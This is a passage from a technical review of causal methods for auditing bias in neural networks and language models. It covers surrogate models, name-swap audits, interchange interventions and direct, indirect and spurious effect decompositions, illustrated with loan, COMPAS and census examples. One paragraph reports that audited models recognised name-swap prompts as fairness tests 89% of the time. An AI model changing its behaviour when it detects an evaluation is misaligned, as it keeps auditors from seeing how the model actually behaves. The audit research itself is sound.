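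Robeer and colleagues conclude that these features barely affected the network, but their test is too insensitive to support that. The network classified about 20% of all comments as negative. Even if it classified 30% of comments with female words as negative, a forest whose only inputs were those words would be most accurate if it predicted "not negative" every time, which gives an F1 score of 0%. They also found that diagrams drawn from different subsamples were nearly identical, but they compared only which edges were present, not the arrowheads, which distinguish a cause from a correlation.

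### A surrogate with a causal diagram inside

FCI produces a diagram but no numbers. *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) builds a surrogate that predicts the network's score by following a causal diagram, whose arrows connect concepts. These are readable yes-or-no features, such as "suspicious device" in a fraud detector. The analyst must supply the concepts and the diagram, though an algorithm can propose the arrows.

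The surrogate estimates how likely each concept is to be present. For a concept k whose causes in the diagram are the concepts j, the estimate c_k satisfies

logit(c_k) = b_k + logit(u_k) + Σ w_jk logit(c_j)

Here logit means log-odds, b_k is a constant, w_jk is the strength of the arrow from j to k, and u_k is the part of concept k that its causes in the diagram do not explain. A similar formula, without u_k, gives the score. To find a concept's effect on one decision, the analyst sets the concept to present or absent, removes the arrows that point to it, and calculates how much the score changes.

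The researchers tested this on a network that recognised small birds called warblers and on one that detected fraud against online retailers. They defined fidelity as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the surrogate's score and the network's.

| Model imitating the network | Warblers | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Causal surrogate, same weights for every case | 94.3% | 96.6% |
| Causal surrogate, weights that vary by case | 98.8% | 99.3% |
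| Ordinary network with no concepts | 96.3% | 97.9% |

The surrogate with varying weights has the highest figures, but they are the least informative because the network's score is one of its inputs. The warbler figures also make every method look better than it is. Only 12.6% of the photographs showed warblers, so if the network's average score was close to that share, a surrogate that scored every bird 0 would have a fidelity of about 87%.

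Even high fidelity would not show that the arrows are right, since different diagrams can reproduce the same scores. Moreira and colleagues assume that the concepts are complete and that there are no hidden confounders, and they acknowledge that completeness is a strong assumption. If the bank's concepts included ethnic group but not district, changing ethnic group in the surrogate would change the surrogate's score but not the network's. The researchers expect their surrogate to copy the network's biases and so reveal them, but they did not test this on a network with a known bias.

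A causal surrogate could also improve the advice that a refused applicant receives. Termine, Antonucci and Facchini, in *Machine Learning Explanations by Surrogate Causal Models (MaLESCaMo)*, describe Peter, a factory worker whose loan application a bank rejects. An ordinary counterfactual explanation might recommend a higher salary without accounting for the job change he would probably need to get it. They propose generating cases similar to Peter's, labelling them with the network and using an algorithm like FCI to draw a diagram from the results. But software usually creates such cases by changing the features at random, so the relationship between job and salary would reflect how the software made the cases rather than how employers pay people.

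### Changing one input and leaving the rest alone

An auditor who can submit her own inputs can test causes directly instead of inferring them from correlations. Sani and colleagues describe a 2020 incident in which Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a gun, and one in a light-skinned hand as an electronic device. These were different photographs, so something other than skin colour could have caused the different labels. But when someone crudely recoloured the dark skin as light beige, the label "gun" changed to "monocular". Google apologised and revised the system, but denied there was evidence of systemic bias related to skin colour.

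One altered photograph shows that skin colour can matter, but not how often or by how much. To measure that, the auditor needs many cases. Suppose that, unlike the network in the loan example, f reads the ethnic group A as well as all the other features, X. The gap in average scores between the groups has two parts:

E[S | A = 1] − E[S | A = 0] = E[f(1, X) − f(0, X) | A = 1] + { E[f(0, X) | A = 1] − E[f(0, X) | A = 0] }

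The first term on the right is the average effect of changing only the ethnic group. The term in curly brackets comes from differences between the groups' other features. In the loan example, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.74 − 0.59 = 0.15, the weight the surrogate wrongly gave to ethnic group.

If the auditor invents the applications and assigns the ethnic group at random, X has the same distribution in both groups and the part in curly brackets disappears, apart from chance differences. A regression's weight on ethnic group then estimates a causal effect. The auditor can trust that weight even if the regression's fidelity to the network is otherwise low. She can remove the chance differences by submitting every application once for each group. The kidney audit by Han and colleagues used random assignment, drawing its simulated patients' races independently of everything else.

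*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) applied the approach to Claude 2.0, now an old model. The researchers used a language model to help write 70 scenarios that call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They filled in each scenario with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, giving 9,450 prompts. They then fitted a mixed-effects regression to the log-odds of "yes", estimating an overall effect for each characteristic while letting the effect vary between scenarios. Claude 2.0 tended to favour women and non-white people over white men. The effects were generally smaller when names conveyed race and gender than when the prompt stated them.

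### What recent audits of language models found

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, based their audit on field experiments in which economists sent employers matching applications under different names. They gave each of 14 language models 24,024 pairs of job applications for 6,006 real vacancies. The two applications in a pair differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. The model had to answer yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

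| Model | Released | White names' yes rate minus Black names', in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

Only pairs with two different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answer was yes for only the white name in 953 pairs and for only the Black name in 443, so the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. A large field experiment on American employers found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in the same direction. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black ones. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from 2023, which is weak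 evidence about the earlier generation.

Reporting only how often the name changed the answer would have exaggerated the bias, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answer changed in 5.8% of pairs, nearly three times the gap. Language models can also change their answers when given the same prompt again. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study in which a clinical model did this in 8.7% of repeats, and in 17.9% when the decision concerned controlled drugs. Auditors call this rate the noise floor, and a rate of changed answers below it is not evidence of bias. But random changes should favour each group about equally often, so they cannot plausibly explain a split as uneven as 953 to 443.

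Young and Matthews measured the noise floor in an audit in which 17 language models, some with several settings, assessed patients in pain. Each case appeared with four races and two sexes. In the larger of their two studies, they compared other patients with a white man 1,386 times. About 69 of those comparisons would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone, so they corrected for the number of tests, and no difference remained significant. They also showed that differences in rated pain were small, within one point on a scale from 0 to 10.

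The results for opioids are much less conclusive, since the first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, made 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In each field, they attached 40 full names to each of 12 applications. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the yes rate for Black names was 0.2 percentage points lower than for white names, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher. They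 also planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings to test whether their method could detect them. They estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish planted disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero.

The researchers also nearly reported a false bias. In a side test of different wordings, Black names appeared to lower scores by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the two groups of names had been attached to different applications, and those with Black names were weaker, averaging 2.96 under the original wording against 3.39 for the comparison group. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01. Differences in application quality had produced nearly all of the original gap, just as the district produced the surrogate's weight on ethnic group.

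Together, these audits suggest that a name has a small effect on the average decision of most recent models. Gao and colleagues had enough pairs to detect gaps of less than one point, but the other audits could have missed gaps that small. Larger effects can also cancel out and leave a small average, as they did in the hiring study by Hoffmann and colleagues. Bias can involve characteristics other than race. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that language models favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones.

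### Unrealistic inputs and names that signal more than race

The effect an auditor measures is an average over the applications she used. Suppose the earlier network that reads ethnic group raises an applicant's score from 0.55 to 0.65 in district P when the applicant is moved from group A = 0 to group A = 1. In district Q, the same change lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.50. If the auditor invents equal numbers of applications from each district, the average effect is ½ (0.10) + ½ (−0.30) = −0.10. If she uses real applicants from group A = 0 and 70% of them live in district P, the average is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × (−0.30) = −0.02. If 80% live there, it is +0.02. All three are causal effects of ethnic group on the score, but an auditor could draw different conclusions from them about whom the network favours.

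Randomly combined features can also produce impossible applicants, such as an 18-year-old with 20 years' experience. A network may respond to such an application in ways it never would to a real one. The simplest remedy is to take real applications and change only the protected attribute. Some results will still be hard to interpret, because the changed attribute may clash with another detail, such as a women's college on the CV of someone now described as a man.

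An application rarely states the applicant's race, so auditors often change the name instead. But a name can also suggest social class, age or whether someone was born abroad. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design cannot separate race from class. If an auditor uses only one name per group, she cannot tell whether an effect comes from race or from that particular name. Young and Matthews therefore recommend several names per group. But more names will not separate race from class if all the Black names also suggest a lower social class than the white ones.

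Different signals of the same race can lead to different conclusions. Young and Matthews describe a study by Tonneau and colleagues, based on 14.8 million prompts, in which the size and even the direction of the measured bias depended on the signal. Developers may also have trained a model to be more careful when a prompt mentions race explicitly. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models sets of applications that differed only in name and asked what the request was for. In 89% of cases, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias without that being suggested. When the researchers disguised the test by varying the quality of the applications, this happened only 2% of the time. The models ranked all the applications that differed only in name equally, but they did the same when only a hobby differed, so the ties do not show a hidden preference.

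Changing an applicant's name leaves the district, school and work history unchanged. The test therefore measures how the network responds to the name, not everything the applicant's race may have contributed to the application. Whether those other factors count as effects of race depends on a causal diagram of society, which querying the network can't provide.

### Swapping the network's internal states

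Input tests show that changing the name changes the decision, but they don't show how the network gets from one to the other. Two networks could make the same decision as each other for every name, even if one infers the applicant's race from the name and the other reacts separately to hundreds of names. The owner can investigate this with causal abstraction, which tests whether the steps of a simple causal model match the steps inside the network.

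The Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a small network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum, S₁, and then adds the third. The analyst also guesses which part of the network holds S₁. She tests both guesses as follows:

1. Run the simple model on 1, 3 and 5. S₁ is 4 and the output is 9.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6. S₁ is 9 and the output is 15.
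3. Repeat the first run, but replace S₁ with the 9 from the second. The output is now 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Do the same with the network. Copy the state of the chosen neuron from the run on 4, 5 and 6 into the run on 1, 3 and 5, and see whether the output is 14.

If the neuron held only the first number, the swap would give 4 + 3 + 5 = 12. Both networks add correctly, so an analyst could not tell them apart by their ordinary outputs. The analyst repeats the swap, called an interchange intervention, for many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network and the simple model agree. It measures how well the simple model matches the network's internal computation as well as its outputs.

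The hard part is finding where the network stores a variable. The Stanford researchers describe the number of possible matches as astronomically large, and a network may also spread one variable across many neurons that hold other information too. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a common solution, distributed alignment search. A computer searches for a subspace, which is a set of directions in the network's activations, instead of choosing particular neurons. It adjusts the subspace until swapping that part of the activations alone has the predicted effect.

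*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) used this search to study racial bias in two small language models. The researchers asked Gemma 2B whether to admit university applicants, giving it each applicant's name, grades, activities and letters of recommendation. They used names to convey race and drew the qualifications independently of the names. Gemma admitted 26% more white than Black applicants, a gap of about 15 percentage points.

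They then looked for the part of Gemma's activations that carried race. With h for the activations at one point in the network, they replaced the target applicant's h with

h′ = P⊥ h(target) + P h(donor)

P picks out the part of the activations in the candidate subspace, and P⊥ picks out the rest. The target keeps her own qualifications but receives the donor's racial information. If the subspace is right, Gemma should make the same decision as it would if the target's application had carried the donor's name. In the best cases, the two decisions matched 74% to 85% of the time.

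If changing the information about race inside a network changes its decisions, the network uses that information. Merely finding the information there does not prove this. Nguyen and Tan gave every applicant the average value in the subspace, which removed the differences between races there. They submitted each set of qualifications with names from four racial groups and measured how much the decisions varied. Averaging reduced this variation by 37% to 57% in Gemma. Instructing Gemma not to discriminate increased it by 45% in the admissions task and cut the acceptance rate by 25 percentage points.

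These results do not yet amount to a simple causal explanation of Gemma. Nguyen and Tan used Gemma's response to a changed name as the standard for each swap, rather than writing down a readable rule for admissions and testing it. The subspace that worked best had 500 of the 2,048 available dimensions, which is a lot for a single characteristic. Since the search favors anything about a name that changes the decision, the subspace may also encode gender or social class. Much of the bias remained after averaging, so other parts of the network probably contribute to it.

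The subspace also did not generalize reliably. The one found for admissions helped reduce bias in a hiring task, but the correction could fail when the researchers reworded the admissions prompt or stated race outright. A bank that changed its application form would therefore have to repeat the whole test.

The owner can also reverse the procedure and train the network to match a simple causal model. Interchange intervention training, described by the Stanford AI Lab, performs swaps during training and adjusts the network until its outputs agree with the simple model's. A bank could write a model in which income and debts determine an applicant's ability to repay, and only that ability affects the score. If the trained network passed the swap test on new pairs of applicants, the bank would have good evidence that its simple explanation describes how the network works. The bank would still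 have to check that the part of the network representing ability to repay had not picked up information about the district.

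## How does a causal model divide a disparity into paths?

Changing the name on an application tests only the arrow from ethnic group to the score. Much of the gap between real groups may come through other paths, such as applicants' jobs and incomes. To find out how much comes through each path, the bank needs both its network and a causal model of its applicants.

The size of a gap does not show how it arose. In a well-known set of admissions figures from the University of California, Berkeley, men were 14 percentage points more likely than women to win a place. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) gives two sets of equations that each produce this gap. In one, the university ignores sex, but 70% of men and only 50% of women apply to science departments, which admit 80% of applicants, while arts and humanities departments admit 10%. In the other, the choice of department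 makes no difference, and the university adds 14 percentage points to every man's chance of admission. A court would treat these two universities very differently. An auditor could tell them apart from records of who applied to which department, but only if she had considered department as a possible path from sex to admission.

### The standard fairness model

*Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) presents a general-purpose causal diagram called the standard fairness model. The analyst sorts the variables into the protected attribute A, confounders Z, mediators W and the output. A and Z can both affect W, and all three can affect the output. A and Z may be correlated, but A does not affect Z. For the COMPAS data, Plečko and Bareinboim put age and sex in Z, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge in W.

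The analyst does not have to specify how the variables within Z, or within W, affect one another, which makes the model much easier to draw than a full diagram. She makes an assumption whenever she leaves out an arrow, because that rules out the effect. An arrow she includes only allows for an effect, so it does no harm if the effect turns out to be zero. In the earlier loan example, the gap that came from the district would count as indirect if ethnic group affects where people live, and as spurious if ethnic group and district only share a cause.

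The model also assumes that no hidden variable affects more than one of these sets, apart from whatever links A and Z. If the records include every input to f, this assumption must hold for the score, but a hidden variable could still distort the link between ethnic group and income.

### From one group's average to the other's

For an applicant in group A = 0, S(1, W₀) is the score she would get if the network were given 1 as her group while her job, income and other mediators kept their actual values, W₀. S(1, W₁) is the score she would get if the mediators also changed to W₁, the values they would have had if she had belonged to group 1. The bank can compute S(1, W₀) by editing the group on her application, but it has to estimate W₁ from data about other people.

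The decomposition walks from one group's average score to the other's, changing one thing at a time.

| Stage | Group that the network reads | Mediators typical of | Confounders typical of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0's actual average | 0 | group 0 | group 0 |
| After the direct effect | 1 | group 0 | group 0 |
| After the indirect effect | 1 | group 1 | group 0 |
| After the spurious effect (group 1's actual average) | 1 | group 1 | group 1 |

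Zhang and Bareinboim define the three effects as follows:

- DE = E[S(1, W₀) | A = 0] − E[S(0, W₀) | A = 0]
- IE = E[S(1, W₀) | A = 0] − E[S(1, W₁) | A = 0]
- SE = E[S(1, W₁) | A = 0] − E[S(1, W₁) | A = 1]

Their formula for the total disparity is then

E[S | A = 1] − E[S | A = 0] = DE − IE − SE

IE and SE have minus signs because they measure changes from group 1 back to group 0, while DE measures a change from group 0 to group 1. Subtracting a backward change is the same as adding the forward one. If every effect were measured forward from group 0's starting point, the three numbers would not generally add up to the gap, because a better job may help an applicant more when the network treats that applicant as belonging to group 1. Later papers often flip the two signs when they report results, so that the direct, indirect and spurious effects add up to the gap.

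Under the model's assumptions, every average in the formula can come from one expression, in which the sum runs over all values of z and w:

Σ f(a, z, w) P(w | a′, z) P(z | a″)

Here a is the group given to the network, a′ is the group whose mediators are used, and a″ is the group whose confounders are used. The bank gets f by running the network, and it gets the two probabilities from its records. The direct effect is the easiest to calculate. The bank takes every real application from group 0, changes the group to 1, and averages the changes in score. Calculating the other two effects requires enough people from both groups at each value of Z. For example, if nobody over 60 in the records belongs to group 1, the bank has no data on what jobs such people would have. To split a gap in repayment instead of scores, the analyst replaces f with an estimate of the chance of repaying.

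When every relationship is linear and no variables interact, which is seldom true of neural networks, the effects can be calculated from regression weights. The direct effect is the weight of A on S. The indirect effect is the difference in W that A produces, multiplied by the weight of W on S. The spurious effect is the difference in Z between the groups, multiplied by the total effect of Z on S, including its effect through W.

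### Counterfactual fairness and what it leaves out

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, is probably the best-known causal definition of fairness. A decision is counterfactually fair to an applicant if it would have been the same had she belonged to another group. Changing her group would also change her mediators but not her confounders. The definition therefore covers the direct and indirect effects together and ignores the spurious effect.

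Suppose a network uses only age to score applicants, giving 0.5 to those under 30 and 0.7 to everyone else. In group 0, 60% of applicants are under 30, compared with 30% in group 1, so the average scores are 0.58 and 0.64. Changing an applicant's group would leave her age and score unchanged, so the network is counterfactually fair to every applicant even though the groups' average scores differ by 0.06.

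Zhang and Bareinboim make the same point with a hypothetical lawsuit over religious discrimination. A company hires only people with higher education. Education makes people in this society less religious, and believers tend to live near religious institutions, so hired and rejected applicants differ sharply in religion. An expert witness runs the usual causal tests, including the total effect of religion on hiring, and gets results close to zero. The disparity is entirely spurious, and only a test for spurious effects detects it. The company may well have a good defence, since education matters for the job, but the court needs to know that it must judge the education requirement.

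Counterfactual fairness is a very strict test. If ethnic group affects income, a network that uses income will usually fail it, however well income predicts repayment. Separating the indirect effect of ethnic group, through income, from its direct effect lets a court object to one and accept the other.

Dividing the disparity also reveals direct and indirect effects that cancel each other out. In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, the groups' outcomes differed by less than 1 percentage point, yet the direct and indirect effects were each about 80 points, in opposite directions. Effects can also cancel within a single path. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a start-up that is 20 points less likely to hire young women than young men, and 20 points less likely to hire older men than older women. With equal numbers of young and older applicants, the average direct effect is zero. Because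 the women in their example are younger than the men, averaging over the women alone reveals an effect. Zhang and Bareinboim's definitions average over one group for this reason, though splitting the results by age would reveal much more.

### A worked example

Suppose the bank's network does read ethnic group this time, along with whether an applicant has a permanent job (W = 1) or not (W = 0):

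S = 0.1 + 0.05A + 0.5W

Half of group 0 and 70% of group 1 have permanent jobs, and there are no confounders. The average score is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35 in group 0 and 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.50 in group 1. Of the 15-point gap, 5 points are direct. The other 10 points are indirect and equal the 20-point difference in permanent jobs multiplied by 0.5.

The bank approves every applicant who scores at least 0.5.

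| | No permanent job | Permanent job |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0.10, refused | 0.60, approved |
| A = 1 | 0.15, refused | 0.65, approved |

Everyone with a permanent job gets a loan and nobody else does, so the approval rates are 50% and 70%. This 20-point gap in approvals is entirely indirect, because changing only an applicant's group never changes whether she gets a loan. A third of the gap in scores was direct, but a manager who told a court that a third of the gap in loans was direct would be wrong, even with a perfect account of the network's scores.

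The cut-off can also have the opposite effect. At a threshold of 0.62, the bank would refuse all of group 0 and approve the 70% of group 1 with permanent jobs. If only their group were changed, the half of group 0 with permanent jobs would be approved, so 50 points of the 70-point gap are direct and 20 are indirect.

Even that split depends on the order of the steps. Zhang and Bareinboim give a second version of their formula, which changes the mediators before the network's group input. Better jobs would not help anyone whose group input is still 0, since 0.60 is below the threshold, so the indirect effect is now zero and the direct effect is 70 points. Both versions are correct, but when they differ this much, the bank should report both, because the gap comes from the combination of group and job, and a single split doesn't show that.

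### How much the cut-off adds

Plecko and Bareinboim turn this into a general method in *Mind the Gap*. They define the margin complement, M, as the amount by which the cut-off t moves a person from her score to a yes (1) or a no (0):

M = D − S, where D = 1 if S ≥ t and 0 otherwise

In their hiring example, every woman scored 0.49, every man scored 0.51 and the company hired only the men, so M is −0.49 for each woman and 0.49 for each man. Since D = S + M for each person, the same sum holds along each path. The effect on the decision is the effect on the score plus the effect on M. In the loan example with a threshold of 0.5, this gives the following, in percentage points:

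| Path | Effect on the score | Added by the cut-off | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Indirect | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 15 | 5 | 20 |

The cut-off removed one effect and doubled the other. An auditor who looked only at the totals would see that the cut-off had added 5 points but would miss both changes.

### Comparing the score with what really happened

A gap in scores may reflect a gap in the outcome itself. Plecko and Bareinboim proved that, under the standard fairness model, if S is the best possible score, meaning the true probability of Y given A, Z and W, then the direct, indirect and spurious effects on S equal those on Y. Real networks are not perfect, so an auditor can estimate the effects on S and on Y separately and see where they differ. This resembles comparing a surrogate with an outcome model, except that the difference is divided by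 causal path.

Selective labels are again a problem for a bank. The theorem also gives no assurance of fairness when the recorded outcome is itself unfair. In the hiring example, Y is what human recruiters decided, so a score that predicted Y perfectly would reproduce any prejudice they had.

Plecko and Bareinboim applied the comparison to COMPAS. They imagined a court that accepts indirect and spurious effects of race but no direct effect. The spurious effects on the score and on reoffending did not differ significantly, and the indirect effect was smaller on the score than on reoffending. Race had a significant direct effect on the score but not on reoffending. The cut-off contributed noticeably along all three paths. When the researchers broke down the direct effect by person, they found that a small minority of defendants accounted for most of it.

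A "direct" effect here is one that does not pass through the listed variables, so it need not mean that COMPAS penalises race itself. Race is not among the published inputs, and ProPublica's data lack part of the questionnaire. If non-white defendants' answers to the missing questions raised their scores, the method would report a direct effect of race. That result would still be worth knowing, because it would mean that something raised non-white defendants' scores without a matching rise in recorded reoffending. The evidence for this mismatch is weaker than it seems, because one effect can be significant and another not, even when the two do not differ significantly.

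### Which paths are acceptable?

The decomposition measures the effect along each path but does not determine whether that path is fair. In American law, the doctrine of disparate treatment prohibits a decision-maker from using the protected attribute. Such use corresponds roughly to the direct effect. Disparate impact covers neutral-looking rules that produce very different results for different groups. Under that doctrine, an employer may still use a feature correlated with race or sex if the job requires it, a defence known as business necessity. Someone has to decide which causal paths this defence covers, and the answer cannot be determined from data. For instance, a court might allow Berkeley to consider the department but object to any use of sex.

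Even along an allowed path, an effect can be too large. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, propose that the effect of A on the prediction along an allowed path should equal its effect on the real outcome along the same path, and that the effect along a forbidden path should be zero. In the loan example, suppose that having a permanent job raises the real chance of repayment by only 30 points. The indirect effect on repayment is then 0.3 × 20 = 6 points, while the indirect effect on the network's prediction is 10 points, so the bank could defend only 6 of those 10 points.

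This rule connects two fairness measures, demographic parity and sufficiency. If every path is forbidden, the prediction must not differ between groups, which is demographic parity. If every path is allowed, the prediction should carry over all the real differences between groups. This leads to sufficiency, which means that once the score is known, knowing the group doesn't help predict the outcome. No prediction can satisfy both measures unless the outcome is unrelated to the group. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that choosing between them means choosing which paths to allow, with many intermediate positions that allow some paths and forbid others. That seems right, and it shifts the dispute from formulas to whether differences in jobs, incomes and postcodes may affect the prediction, a question on which courts and customers can have an opinion.

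A cut-off can add to the effect along a path, so Plecko and Bareinboim distinguish a weak and a strong form of business necessity. Both require the effect on the score along an allowed path to match the effect on the real outcome. Under the weak form, the cut-off must not add to that effect, while under the strong form it may add any amount. The bank's cut-off added 10 points to the indirect effect, which the strong form would allow and the weak form would not. The weak form is hard to meet with any fixed cut-off. The bank could meet it by approving each applicant with a probability equal to her score, but then identical applicants could get different decisions.

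Along a forbidden path, the score's effect and the cut-off's contribution must each be zero. The bank would fail this test too, because its score has a direct effect of 5 points, even though the cut-off cancels it and no decision depends directly on ethnic group. The effect still counts because it would matter as soon as the bank used the score to set interest rates or moved its cut-off to 0.62.

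Once someone has ruled a path out, the decomposition can predict how much of the gap would remain if that path were closed. Zhang and Bareinboim simulated a system with a total gap of 35.2 points. Closing the spurious path would leave a gap of 12.1 points, and closing the indirect path would leave 30.6. Closing the direct path would leave 27.7, so a rule that only forbade the system to use the protected attribute would have left most of the gap in place.

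They also use the decomposition to propose a limit on affirmative action, which deliberately adds a direct effect in favour of the disadvantaged group. American courts require such policies to be "narrowly tailored". Zhang and Bareinboim interpret this to mean that the added preference should be no larger than the gap that remains through the other paths. If those paths leave a gap of 10 points, a preference of 6 points narrows it to 4, while a preference of 15 creates a gap of 5 points in favour of the disadvantaged group.

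### When the model invents the applicants

The bank's network supplies only the equation for the score, and the equations for everything else about the applicants describe the real world. When a language model writes a description of a person, it supplies all the equations, including those for whether the person goes to university, what they earn and how they live. Any of these equations can create a disparity.

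Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, replaces survey data with a language model's output one piece at a time. He took 8,192 people from each of three American surveys, covering drug use, health and income. Each language model first supplied only the outcome for each real person, such as whether they used marijuana every month. It then supplied the mediators as well, such as education and income, and finally invented the whole person. The models answered in short stories, from which another language model extracted the facts. He compared the effects at each stage with those in the survey to see which of a model's assumptions had changed them.

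Here are two of the results, in percentage points. Each figure is the effect on the rate for Black or Hispanic people relative to white people. Gemma generated the mediators and the outcome, while Qwen generated everything.

| Effect | Marijuana use, survey | Marijuana use, Gemma 3 27B | Diabetes, survey | Diabetes, Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −3.8 | +4.3 | +5.7 | −1.8 |
| Indirect | +0.2 | −0.4 | +2.7 | −6.3 |
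| Spurious | +1.8 | +6.7 | −5.2 | −1.6 |

Among people alike in age, sex, education and income, minorities used marijuana less than white people. In Gemma's stories, they used it more. Qwen reversed both the direct and the indirect effects on diabetes, which would be a dangerous mistake in a medical tool.

In each of ten open-weight models, 7% to 44% of the effects had the opposite sign to the real effect, and 15% to 44% had the right sign but were too large. Some of these reversals mean little, because a real effect as small as 0.2 points can change sign by chance. Models from the same developer had no more similar effects than models from different developers, so auditing one is a poor way to judge the developer's other models. Plečko left out closed models because of the cost, and the strongest current systems may do better.

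Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, go on to remove effects the user considers unacceptable. Their system identifies the characteristics that a prompt mentions or asks for, uses survey data to estimate how they are related, and obtains a causal diagram from a library or a language model. The user then chooses which effects to remove and which paths to keep. The system adjusts the survey data to match these choices, draws a set of characteristics from the adjusted data, and instructs the language model to write a story containing them.

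The test used four language models on the same three surveys and a simulated population. These are the average sizes, in percentage points, of the effects on the last characteristic in each story, such as salary.

| Effects removed | What the figures measure | Original population | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | direct effect | 6.8 | 1.3 |
| Indirect | indirect effect | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Spurious | spurious effect | 3.0 | 0.1 |
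| All three | total gap | 6.6 | 0.5 |

A user who regards education as a legitimate reason for pay differences would want to keep the effects of sex on salary that run through education. When the researchers also tried this in the simulated population, the gap between women's and men's chances of earning less than $50,000 fell from 9.3 points to 4.2 instead of disappearing. A user cannot always keep one path without keeping others. If she allows effects through employment, and sex also affects employment through education, she generally has to allow effects through education too, or make stronger assumptions.

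All four language models gave similar results, but a separate statistical model now draws the characteristics, and the language model only writes them up. The method therefore controls the stories without correcting or explaining what the language model has learned. It suits invented people, such as test cases for a new benefits system. A bank could not use it in the same way to decide on a real applicant, because the bank cannot replace the applicant's actual income with a drawn one.

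The measurements can fail when the groups have too little in common. One of the prompting methods that Okanović and colleagues used for comparison had an average error of 1,076 percentage points, although a gap between two rates cannot exceed 100. They traced the error to an estimate based on too few comparable people from both groups. A wrong causal diagram produces no such obvious sign of error. In the survey tests, the researchers used the same diagram to remove the effects and to check that they were gone, so they would not have noticed a misplaced arrow.

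## How much does the answer depend on the assumed causal diagram?

Changing a few variables in a causal diagram can turn a mostly direct effect into a mostly spurious one. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) describes FAIRMIND, a program whose user states which variables are confounders and which are mediators. The program calculates the effects, and a language model explains them to non-specialists. The researchers used it twice to explain why women in the Adult census data are more likely than men to have incomes of $50,000 or less.

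| | First analysis | Second analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Confounders | education | relationship, native country |
| Mediators | working hours | working hours, occupation |
| Total gap | about 19 points | 17.4 points |
| Direct effect | about 16 points | −0.5 points |
| Spurious effect | at most 3 points | 16.8 points (97%) |

A lawyer could cite the first analysis as evidence of sex discrimination. From the second, the paper concludes that there is no substantial discrimination.

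The two totals should be equal because the total gap is just the percentage of women with low incomes minus the percentage of men with low incomes, which doesn't depend on the diagram. The most likely cause of the difference is how FAIRMIND estimates probabilities. To avoid having combinations of values with no data, it adds one imaginary person per income level to every possible combination. The first analysis has 160 combinations of sex, education and hours. The second has more than 30,000 combinations, for about 49,000 real people. In rare combinations, the imaginary people move the estimate towards 50%, which would shrink the gap. Comparing the program's total with the gap in the raw percentages would reveal this problem.

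The relationship variable causes a more serious problem, because two of its values are "husband" and "wife". The Census Bureau collected these data in 1994, when every husband was legally a man and every wife a woman. Adjusting for relationship means comparing men and women with the same value of this variable, and there are no female husbands to compare with male ones. FAIRMIND has to rely on its imaginary people, among whom a female husband has a 50% chance of a low income. If about half of the real husbands have low incomes, the program will estimate almost no effect of sex among husbands, whatever women earn.

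Relationship is also wrongly treated as a confounder. The standard fairness model requires that the protected attribute does not affect the confounders, but a married person's sex determines whether the census lists them as a husband or a wife. When Berarducci and colleagues analyse race in the same data, they treat relationship as a mediator. Doing the same for sex would correct the variable's role in the diagram, but the "husband" category would still lack women. A better remedy is to merge "husband" and "wife" into "married", so that both sexes appear in every category.

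The 97% is therefore very weak evidence that sex does not affect pay. The first analysis is also flawed, because it treats education as something sex cannot affect and leaves out occupation. Any effect of sex that runs through occupation but not through hours is thus counted as direct.

Nobody can observe what a person in real income data would have earned if their sex were different, but a bank can change the group on each application and rerun its network. The direct effect it measures this way does not depend on where the diagram places the other inputs. The bank still needs the diagram to divide the rest of the gap into indirect and spurious effects, and to explain why repayment differs between groups.

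### Does race affect a COMPAS score?

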